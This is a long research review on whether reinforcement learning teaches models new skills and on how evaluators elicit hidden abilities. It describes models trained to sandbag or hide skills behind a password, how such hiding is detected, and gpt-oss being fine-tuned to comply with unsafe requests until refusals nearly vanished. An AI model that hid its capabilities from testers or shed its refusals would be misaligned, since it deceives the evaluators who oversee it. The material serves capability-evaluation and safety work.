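When a reasoning model solves a problem that its base model failed in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning may have taught it the method. But the method may also have appeared many times in the pretraining data, and the base model may just have been very unlikely to use it on that problem. Telling which is true requires knowing what the pretraining data contained, and only the developers know that for the Llama and Qwen models used in most of the experiments so far. Olmo 3's public data help only partly, because a way of reasoning is very hard to search for in trillions of tokens, even though a specific sentence is easy to find.

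Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on data they generated themselves. Others have taught released models a task so artificial that no web page is likely to contain it.

### Arithmetic problems of known length

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used a program that generates arithmetic word problems. The program generates a structure of which quantities depend on which others, then turns it into a story on a topic such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations needed to reach the answer sets the difficulty.

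The researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew that its pretraining data contained no longer problems. They then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning, each on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In the tests, an answer counted only if every intermediate step was correct, which excludes lucky guesses.

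On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt but never raised pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts. The largest gain was 42%. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. A model that almost never solves a training problem gets almost no reward to learn from.

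A reduction in careless slips probably doesn't explain the improvement on long problems. If independent slips were the reason the base model solved a 17-operation problem only once in 10,000 attempts, it would get each operation right about 58% of the time. It would then solve a 10-operation problem in 0.4% of attempts, for a pass@128 of only about 42%. Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect pass@128 within the pretraining range, so the base model seems to have lacked something specific to longer problems. However, 128 attempts are too few to rule out that it could solve longer problems on rare occasions.

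A second experiment used problems in two story settings and varied how much of the pretraining data came from the second. The pretraining data included problems of every length up to 20 operations in the first setting, but any problems in the second had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. The model learned to solve longer problems in the second setting, even those with 20 operations, when that setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it had made up 0.1% or none.

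This exposure was a small share of the data, but it still amounted to 100 million of the 10 billion tokens. The same amount would be only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters, so the 1% threshold is of little help in judging which subjects a large model has seen often enough.

Zhang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning to mid-training on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. With roughly the same compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. They count each reinforcement learning problem as about 20,000 tokens of ordinary training, because the model writes six attempts at it. At that rate, the run with reinforcement learning alone would have used the equivalent of about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with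 1 billion for mid-training alone, so the budgets may not have been quite equal.

### Composing functions that the model knows separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model whose earlier training data are unknown. They therefore wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Without further training, no model could predict what func_16 does to a string.

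The researchers first taught Llama each function separately. Llama answered questions about single functions with their code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. After that, the prompts gave only the functions' names. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding it only for the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that were not used in this reinforcement learning, so the model had never seen them together.

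Three of the functions illustrate what counts as new. Let f remove repeated neighbouring letters, g add the reversed string to the end, and h remove the vowels.

| Problem | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| f(seed) | The second "e" goes | sed |
| g(f(seed)) | sed, then sed + des | seddes |
| f(g(seed)) | seed + dees, then the repeated letters go | sedes |
| h(g(f(seed))) | seddes, then the vowels go | sdds |

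The fine-tuning taught the model to solve problems like that in the first row. If f, g and h are among the functions reserved for testing, the second and third rows are new combinations, and they show that the model has to apply the functions in the right order. The problem in the last row is also longer than any in the training. The table below gives the approximate accuracy on new combinations after different kinds of further training.

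| Further training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% | 15% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. If it had applied them one after another with that accuracy, it would have solved 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. So it could apply individual functions but did not combine them. On five-function problems, the advantage of the model trained on combinations grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions more frequent, the gap should have shrunk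 with more attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the mistakes on three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on combinations, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers, for instance by working out only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its failures came from getting a single function wrong. That may be partly because the model had learned the functions on strings of 3 to 10 letters, and some functions, such as g, which doubles the length, can produce longer strings.

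The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from 17% to 35% after reinforcement learning on string combinations, even though the model had received none on Countdown. But it had been fine-tuned on the basic skills of Countdown, and a version without that fine-tuning failed completely.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the fine-tuned model to combine the functions, but weaker evidence that the original Llama could not. Llama's training data surely included a great deal of computer code in which one function is applied to the result of another. Fine-tuning on 116,000 examples that each used a single function could have trained the model to apply only one, and reinforcement learning may have partly undone this. Showing the fine-tuned model a few solved combinations in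 the prompt would be a useful check.

### When reinforcement learning teaches combinations

Even when models know the separate skills, they need training that rewards combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models individual mathematical skills. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but almost none that required two skills together. This matches Yuan and colleagues' result for training on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills much more than training on separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

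A reward for combinations doesn't help if the model almost never receives it. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested similar string problems with four functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%, even after 80 million tokens of training. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked combinations, accuracy reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50%, using half as many tokens in total. With only functions that keep the string's length unchanged, the figures were 48% and 61%, which is consistent with longer strings causing some of the errors.

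Imitation can also teach composition, although fine-tuning scored poorly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a small model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 30 to 100 combinations of functions solved 3,125 new combinations almost perfectly when it worked step by step. A model trained only on single functions did not. Fine-tuning probably did worse in Yuan and colleagues' experiment because they trained the model on its own correct answers, and a model that rarely combines functions properly produces few good examples to imitate.

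Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so that they could check every step it later took. Reinforcement learning first made the model better at single steps. The model then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, which it reused on other problems. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers improved it quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off, and the model produced many shortcuts that broke the rules. One likely reason is that an answer can reach the right result through an invalid step, which the model then learns to copy.

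### Skills that the starting model lacks

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to a different method, not just a merged shortcut made of steps it knew. They invented an arithmetic of 11 numbers with scrambled labels and gave a small Qwen chat model two kinds of problem: carrying out a list of operations, and finding the number that a list of operations had started from. Working forwards suits the first kind, and undoing the operations from the end suits the second.

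Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one model on 2,048 solutions that worked only forwards, only backwards, or sometimes one way and sometimes the other. All three scored about 80% on problems with 2 to 5 steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with 6 to 9 steps, the copy trained on both methods had learned which one to use and reached at least 95%. The forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only copy at about 50%, with essentially no improvement on problems that didn't suit each one's method. The researchers saw no new method appear.

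This result may understate what reinforcement learning can find, because the runs were short (at most 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems) and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. But it shows how a model can get stuck on an unsuitable method. That method still earned some reward, and the model apparently never used the better one often enough for training to reinforce it.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 4.2), goes further and argues that a base model must already have the basic skills that post-training builds on. The paper is mainly about network designs and reports no new post-training runs, so this argument rests on two earlier parts of the same series. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, failed to teach it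 this. Fine-tuning the whole network worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining, and Allen-Zhu considers that to be continued pretraining. In the other, it was similarly difficult to teach models to compare or classify memorised facts unless they wrote the facts down first.

The new experiments in Part 4.2 show that a basic skill can be missing from a fairly large model. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. In one test, each model received the birth years of three people and statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would score 33%, and almost every model scored close to that. Only the 8-billion-parameter models of the usual Transformer design did better, at about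 50%. A model that followed the same-year link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would get that score. Most of the advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

Allen-Zhu tried other wordings and answer formats without success. However, the test seems to require the year immediately, and a model that first wrote down the link might do much better. Post-training could teach a model to do this without changing how well it links two facts internally. Allen-Zhu also advises putting reasoning examples into pretraining early rather than waiting until mid-training, which is plausible, but Part 4.2 did not test it. Zhang and colleagues found that examples added in mid-training worked well, although their model had already learned the same kind of arithmetic in pretraining.

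In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, fairly brief fine-tuning taught 25 new functions to Llama. Llama could already carry out those functions when it saw their code, so the fine-tuning mainly had to teach it which name stood for which operation. That is much easier than learning to correct mistakes, so the experiment isn't a clear counterexample.

### Varying the amount of each kind of training

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models from scratch on public web text, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters. They then continued pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuned the models on worked answers and applied reinforcement learning. Web text gives less control than an invented task, because nobody knows exactly which skills it teaches, but the experiments show how the results depend on the amount of each kind of training. They fully decayed the learning rate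 in every run, so shorter runs can be compared fairly with longer ones.

More pretraining improved scores at first, but the gains levelled off. For the 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on simple language tests rose from 46% to 52% as pretraining grew from 20 to 80 billion tokens. Another 80 billion tokens added less than one percentage point. Mathematics scores after post-training also levelled off. The larger model needed more data to benefit from its size, as the table of mathematics scores shows.

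| Model and pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 |

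Reinforcement learning added between 4 and 6 points in every row. Doubling the 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining added nearly 11 points before any reinforcement learning. In these models, scores depended mostly on earlier training.

Continued pretraining on mathematics helped more than extra web text. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 6% of a corrected set of GSM8K problems without it, and 21% after continued pretraining on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of the original web text. When the model had no continued pretraining at all, reinforcement learning left some scores, including pass@16, lower than they were after fine-tuning alone.

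Qi and colleagues found that pass@16 fell sharply after about four passes through the reinforcement learning data, while the share of correct answers on solvable problems kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly increases the model's confidence in answers it could already produce. Yet for the 1-billion-parameter model with 160 billion tokens of pretraining, pass@16 in mathematics rose from 34.5% to 45.1% after reinforcement learning. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the model had become able to solve those extra problems or could already solve them, but only rarely.

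### Different starting points, different results

Most of these results agree once they are sorted by what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

| Skill before reinforcement learning | Example | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Already common | Problems with 2 to 10 operations (Zhang and colleagues) | More reliable, but no gain in pass@128 |
| Present but rare | Problems with 11 to 14 operations (Zhang and colleagues) | More reliable, and the model solves some longer problems too |
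| Parts present but not combined | String functions (Yuan and colleagues) | The model learns to combine them if training rewards combinations |
| Absent | Working backwards in the forwards-only model (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | Little or no gain |

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two of these starting points by giving the same reinforcement learning data to a model fine-tuned on separate skills and to one fine-tuned on the combined task. Reinforcement learning improved only the reliability of the combined-task model, and the version without it caught up at 32 attempts per problem. For the separate-skills model, the advantage from reinforcement learning persisted at large numbers of attempts. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that studies which found no growth in coverage had mostly tested familiar mathematics and code.

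The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. A model that has never seen two functions combined may combine them correctly by chance, and reinforcement learning depends on such chance successes. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per problem. At that rate, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would solve only about 80 of 50,000 problems. So whether a combination counts as rare or absent depends partly on how many attempts the developer can run.

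The developer can also change the training problems as the model improves. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the model repeatedly and choosing problems that it fails at first but solves after several attempts. For example, a model that has learned to combine two functions solves some problems that combine three, and training on those can prepare it for problems that combine four. Each round depends on what the model could already do, but many rounds might take it far beyond what the base model could do. ProRL's longer training produced some gains of this kind, along with losses.

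Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces new methods. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say it doesn't, while Abdulsalam and colleagues describe their shortcuts as new strategies. Both can be right about their own experiments, since merging known steps is a smaller change than discovering how to work from the other end of a problem.

### From small models to large ones

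The main evidence from 2026 that these findings extend beyond tiny models comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues. They repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B, a released model with 4 billion parameters, on the task of simplifying circuits built from logical operations. After reinforcement learning, the model needed only 16 attempts to find short, valid solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a kind of problem that training had never required. Qwen3-4B is considerably closer to the models used in practice than a 100-million-parameter model, but its earlier data are unknown, so this experiment lacks some of the control that made the first one informative.

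Part 4.2 makes small synthetic experiments more credible in general. Experiments with networks of under 100 million parameters had predicted which network designs would do better, and the predictions largely held at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The predictions did not concern reinforcement learning.

The qualitative pattern seems likely to carry over to large models, because a model of any size can't learn from a reward it never receives. The numerical thresholds probably won't, because larger models have seen far more kinds of text, so fewer skills should be completely absent, and their developers can run more attempts per problem. Ordinary skills also don't divide neatly into parts. One can list the functions in a string problem, but it is much less clear which separate skills a model needs to debug a large program or to recognise a town from its street lamps.

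An experimenter could remove most examples of one kind of reasoning from the mid-training data of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, much as Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken", and then check whether reinforcement learning restores the skill. Removing every example from the pretraining data would be much harder, because no filter can catch every form of a method.

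## Experiments with capabilities hidden or left out on purpose

Knowing a model's training data helps show what it could have learned, but not whether a tester would notice an ability that the model has but doesn't display. Some researchers have tested this by training models to have a known ability that they don't show in ordinary use. The researchers can unlock the ability and measure the model's score with it, which testers normally can't do. The elicitation gap is the difference between this unlocked score and the ordinary score. The researchers then try standard elicitation methods and measure how much of the gap each one closes.

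Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of programming problems in ordinary use and 50% when unlocked. If fine-tuning on a few examples raises its score to 46%, the fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden ability. The unlocked score is a minimum for what the model can do, since another method might beat it.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models on examples that had good answers when the prompt contained a password and answers in the style of a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone without the password therefore saw only weak performance, and the password contained no hint about how to solve a problem.

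Researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance.

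Recovering the locked performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Even so, 300 answers to four-option questions carry at most 600 bits, far too little to teach a model 57 subjects. In a model locked on both mathematics and programming, demonstrations from one usually helped with the other. Demonstrations from a subject that Greenblatt and colleagues had not locked did little.

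Recovery failed in some cases. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed well below their own unlocked scores, however many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for testing a model that may be better at a task than the people who write its demonstrations. The models' explanations of faulty code also stayed well below the unlocked level, even when the models were trained on good reference explanations.

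Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without giving demonstrations. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining faulty code, but it failed in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever got a problem right. So rewarding correct answers can fail to recover a skill that the model has.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a kind designed to be harder to unlock, trained so that their internal processing of the task broke down without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds. On programming, only fine-tuning worked for the harder kind. They recommend fine-tuning where testers have the access it requires.

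That advice may not hold for every hidden ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on similar models made from Mistral. For a password-locked base model, five examples in the prompt gave 58% accuracy, while two kinds of fine-tuning averaged 39% and 28%. For the harder kind of model, fine-tuning did better, with 55% to 58% compared with 27% from examples. The fine-tuning results for the password-locked model varied widely between runs, so better settings might have closed the gap. A tester who doesn't know how an ability is hidden should probably try both methods.

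### Facts that models recognise but don't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in models that nobody had locked. They tested three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Each model answered every question about 1,000 times. Gekhman and colleagues then paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculated

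K = pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score / all pairs

Some scores came from the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to write the answer, or to write "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Others came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations as the model processes the question and answer. The probe was trained on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the test facts itself.

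One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo", which Gemma had written, and "Volvo Buses", which it never wrote and the researchers added. Pairing each of these with each of the four incorrect answers gives eight pairs. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, because it strongly favoured "BMW". Its probability of judging each answer true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

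Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best K from output probabilities (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was better at judging answers when asked.

For 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the sampled ones, and the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a 0.3% chance per attempt has only a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 attempts, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that. Repeated sampling can therefore miss knowledge that a model has stored.

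However, recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and a probe could sometimes pick the right one by luck. With 99 wrong answers on the list, the chance of that would be 1%, so luck can explain much of the result only if the lists were short. Most of this knowledge was also hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among those sampled.

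The models in this study had to answer immediately, and they might have done better if they had reasoned first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning lets models recall simple facts that they otherwise almost never produce. Writing down related facts seems to help the model recall the right answer, and extra tokens help somewhat whatever they contain, perhaps because they give the model more computation. But if the model invents one of the related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

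*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) extends this to larger models. It estimates that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. With reasoning, the failures drop to 11% or 12%. So reasoning training may improve factual answers without adding facts. A model that fails to locate a photograph, as Opus 5 did with the pub in Cape Town, may also have learned the relevant fact but failed to recall it.

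Gekhman and colleagues tested only chat models, so none of this shows that post-training hid the facts. The base versions might have been just as bad at recalling them.

### Knowledge left out of pretraining

To test whether elicitation can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, researchers also need models that never learned the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out documents about biology that someone could misuse. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

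O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions meant as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The models trained on filtered data scored at about chance on that version, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their general abilities.

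O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models in which post-training had only suppressed the knowledge. Even training on unrelated text quickly weakened the suppression, but did not improve the filtered models' scores. This is strong evidence that the suppressed knowledge had survived, since the models could hardly have relearned it from unrelated text.

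Resistance to 300 million tokens of further training is less impressive given that this is only about 0.05% of the pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a large amount in absolute terms, although good data on such subjects may be expensive to collect. The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a test that allows web search could give a very different result from one that doesn't.

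### Speed of recovery as a test

Psychologists have long distinguished between what a person has stored and what they can recall. Since Ebbinghaus's experiments in the nineteenth century, they have measured surviving memory by how much faster someone relearns old material. The same measure works for a language model:

savings = 1 − (training needed to relearn) / (training needed by a comparable model that never had the ability)

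Savings near 100% suggest that the ability was hidden, while savings near zero suggest that it was gone.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a comparison that allows this calculation, with medicine as the subject to remove. They trained one model normally and then applied an unlearning method that disrupts its internal representations of medical text. They trained others on data with the medical content filtered out in different ways. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model did. The savings below follow from their results for 1.8-billion-parameter models.

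| Comparison model | Tokens needed, relative to the unlearned model | Savings of the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents removed | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Medical words visible, but not used as training targets | 3 times | 67% |
| Medical words replaced by a placeholder | 13 times | 92% |

The unlearned model recovered fastest during this fine-tuning, although it had started out substantially worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text. A tester who looked only at that initial score would have concluded that it knew the least medicine.

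But all three savings figures describe the same unlearned model, so the result depends heavily on the model used for comparison. Removing whole documents leaves medical passages in documents about other topics, so a model trained on the remaining documents still learns some medicine. A tester who compared the unlearned model with that one might wrongly conclude that unlearning had erased most of the knowledge.

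A model may retain part of an ability even if relearning it is only slightly faster than learning it for the first time. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a speech model that first learned German and then switched to another language. When retrained on German, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model without the early German. Replacing the model's earliest layers removed this advantage, so part of the German had survived.

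Fast recovery isn't proof of hiding either, because a capable model can quickly learn something new that is close to what it already knows. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested models that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had trained to underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in all of them, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so treating every improvement as a sign of hiding would have produced false positives.

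Other researchers count information instead of training steps. *Bits That Count* measures how much generalisable information a model learns in training, and finds that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of an ability the model already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory behind such measures. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. As with the two-token cues, a large recovery from so little information is hard to attribute to new learning, even without a control model.

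Testers could read a model's internal states instead of retraining it, but the two methods can lead to different conclusions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt or password can bring it out, and erased if only changing the weights can. By that standard, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford used erases knowledge, and the internal readout falls to the level of facts the model never knew. Yet their unlearned model regained its medical ability much faster than the most thoroughly filtered one. Unlearning apparently left something in the weights that makes relearning easier but that the readout doesn't detect. Whether that knowledge counts as hidden or erased depends on whether the concern is people who can only prompt the model or people who can retrain it.

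### How planted cases differ from ordinary post-training

A password-locked model follows a simple rule, whereas ordinary post-training may suppress an ability in ways that depend on the context. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that the good answers in the locking data mostly came from a separate model they had trained specifically for the task. Learning to imitate that model may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to bring back. The locking probably also helped preserve the skill, because the examples with the password kept training the model to use it, which ordinary post-training does not do for an ability it suppresses.

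Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a simple artificial task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but that was still fairly few.

The unlocked score can also be uncertain. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compared models trained to hide their ability to find difficult security flaws in software. None fully retained the ability, partly because the original model was unreliable at the task and partly because the grader was strict. If elicitation fails on such a model, there may have been little to recover.

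Fine-tuning can also hide knowledge unintentionally. In some experiments reported in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), teaching a model new facts pushed all its answers towards the new ones and hid the old facts. The old facts came back as the same fine-tuning continued, without further training on them. But when the new facts followed a pattern that made this shift useful, the shift persisted and the old facts stayed hidden.

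*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how long hidden abilities last. Luo and colleagues pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several equivalent forms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the forms. The models soon stopped writing the missing forms, but could still interpret them in context for orders of magnitude more training steps before losing that ability too. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

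Suppressing the missing forms took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and losing the underlying representations took time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time before the forms are suppressed and quadruple the time before the representations are lost, leaving a longer period in which the ability is hidden but intact. If large models behave the same way, a tester might easily recover an ability from an early post-training checkpoint but find it much harder to recover from a later one, even though both score equally low in ordinary use.

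## How evaluators try to measure a model's full abilities

Someone testing a new model doesn't know the highest score it can reach, so they have to decide which elicitation methods to try and when to stop. Even a simple setting can change the score a lot. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b has three levels of reasoning effort, which the user selects in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model solved 56.3% of AIME 2024 problems at the lowest level and 95.8% at the highest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 5.2% at the lowest level and 14.9% at the highest, or 19.0% at the highest level with tools.

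METR gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do with some further improvement, instead of testing it as it is. First, if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights, other people can fine-tune it. Second, even if the weights stay secure, users can try many prompts and tools. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the relevant abilities. This is harder to conceal if evaluators try to raise the score.

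### Sorting a model's failures

METR recommends that evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best software available. They then run it on development tasks, read the records of its failed attempts and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Correct it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
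| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but leave it in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave any that remain |

The third kind exists because a correction that helps on one task can hurt on another. Telling a model to check its work less often would save tokens but let more mistakes through.

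The score can depend heavily on how evaluators correct spurious failures. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 test tasks, and 20 of its 60 failures are refusals or software crashes. METR lets evaluators count these 20 runs as successes, which would give a score of 60%. They may also fix the problem and rerun the tasks. If the model then completes half of them, its score is 50%. Counting a refusal as a success assumes that the model would have done everything else correctly, so the 60% is probably too high.

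Evaluators also need to recognise spurious failures. METR suggests that such a failure should recur in the same form, and that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct it. Repeatedly assuming that a person will do part of the work would qualify, but making varied mistakes in advanced chemistry would not.

METR acknowledges that all this reading takes a lot of work. METR (2024) aimed for an example protocol that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars. METR described these documents as early drafts, but NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, still refers readers to the protocol for advice on testing agents.

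*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a checklist that the institute uses across its teams. Researchers establish a baseline, run a small pilot study, guard against leaked test data, fix obvious failures and try a range of prompts and tools. They also report the methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. UK AISI calls elicitation partly a craft, because a method that works for one model or task often fails on another.

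UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker. Some can only write prompts, while others know the subject well or can afford to run many copies of a model together. A model's "full ability" therefore differs for each kind of attacker.

### Versions trained not to refuse

Refusals are probably the easiest spurious failures to fix if the evaluator can train the model. Developers can train a "helpful-only" version to comply with every request and test that instead of the version they plan to release.

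Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, went further and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They did this because OpenAI, where they work, was about to publish the model's weights and could not take them back afterwards. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

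OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The imagined attacker's budget for fine-tuning alone could be a substantial fraction of that amount.

Wallace and colleagues started from a nearly final version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already post-trained, and used the reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA held up. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering questions from specialist datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a command-line environment on challenges from hacking competitions.

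Some of the resulting gains in biology came from removing refusals and some from greater ability. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than human experts. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data for that skill.

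The fine-tuned model also performed worse than o3 overall. It scored one point higher on one of the four internal biology tests but did worse on the other three and in cybersecurity. On four further biology tests, which the non-profit SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the two models performed about equally. OpenAI had judged o3 below the level it calls "High" capability, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level too. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

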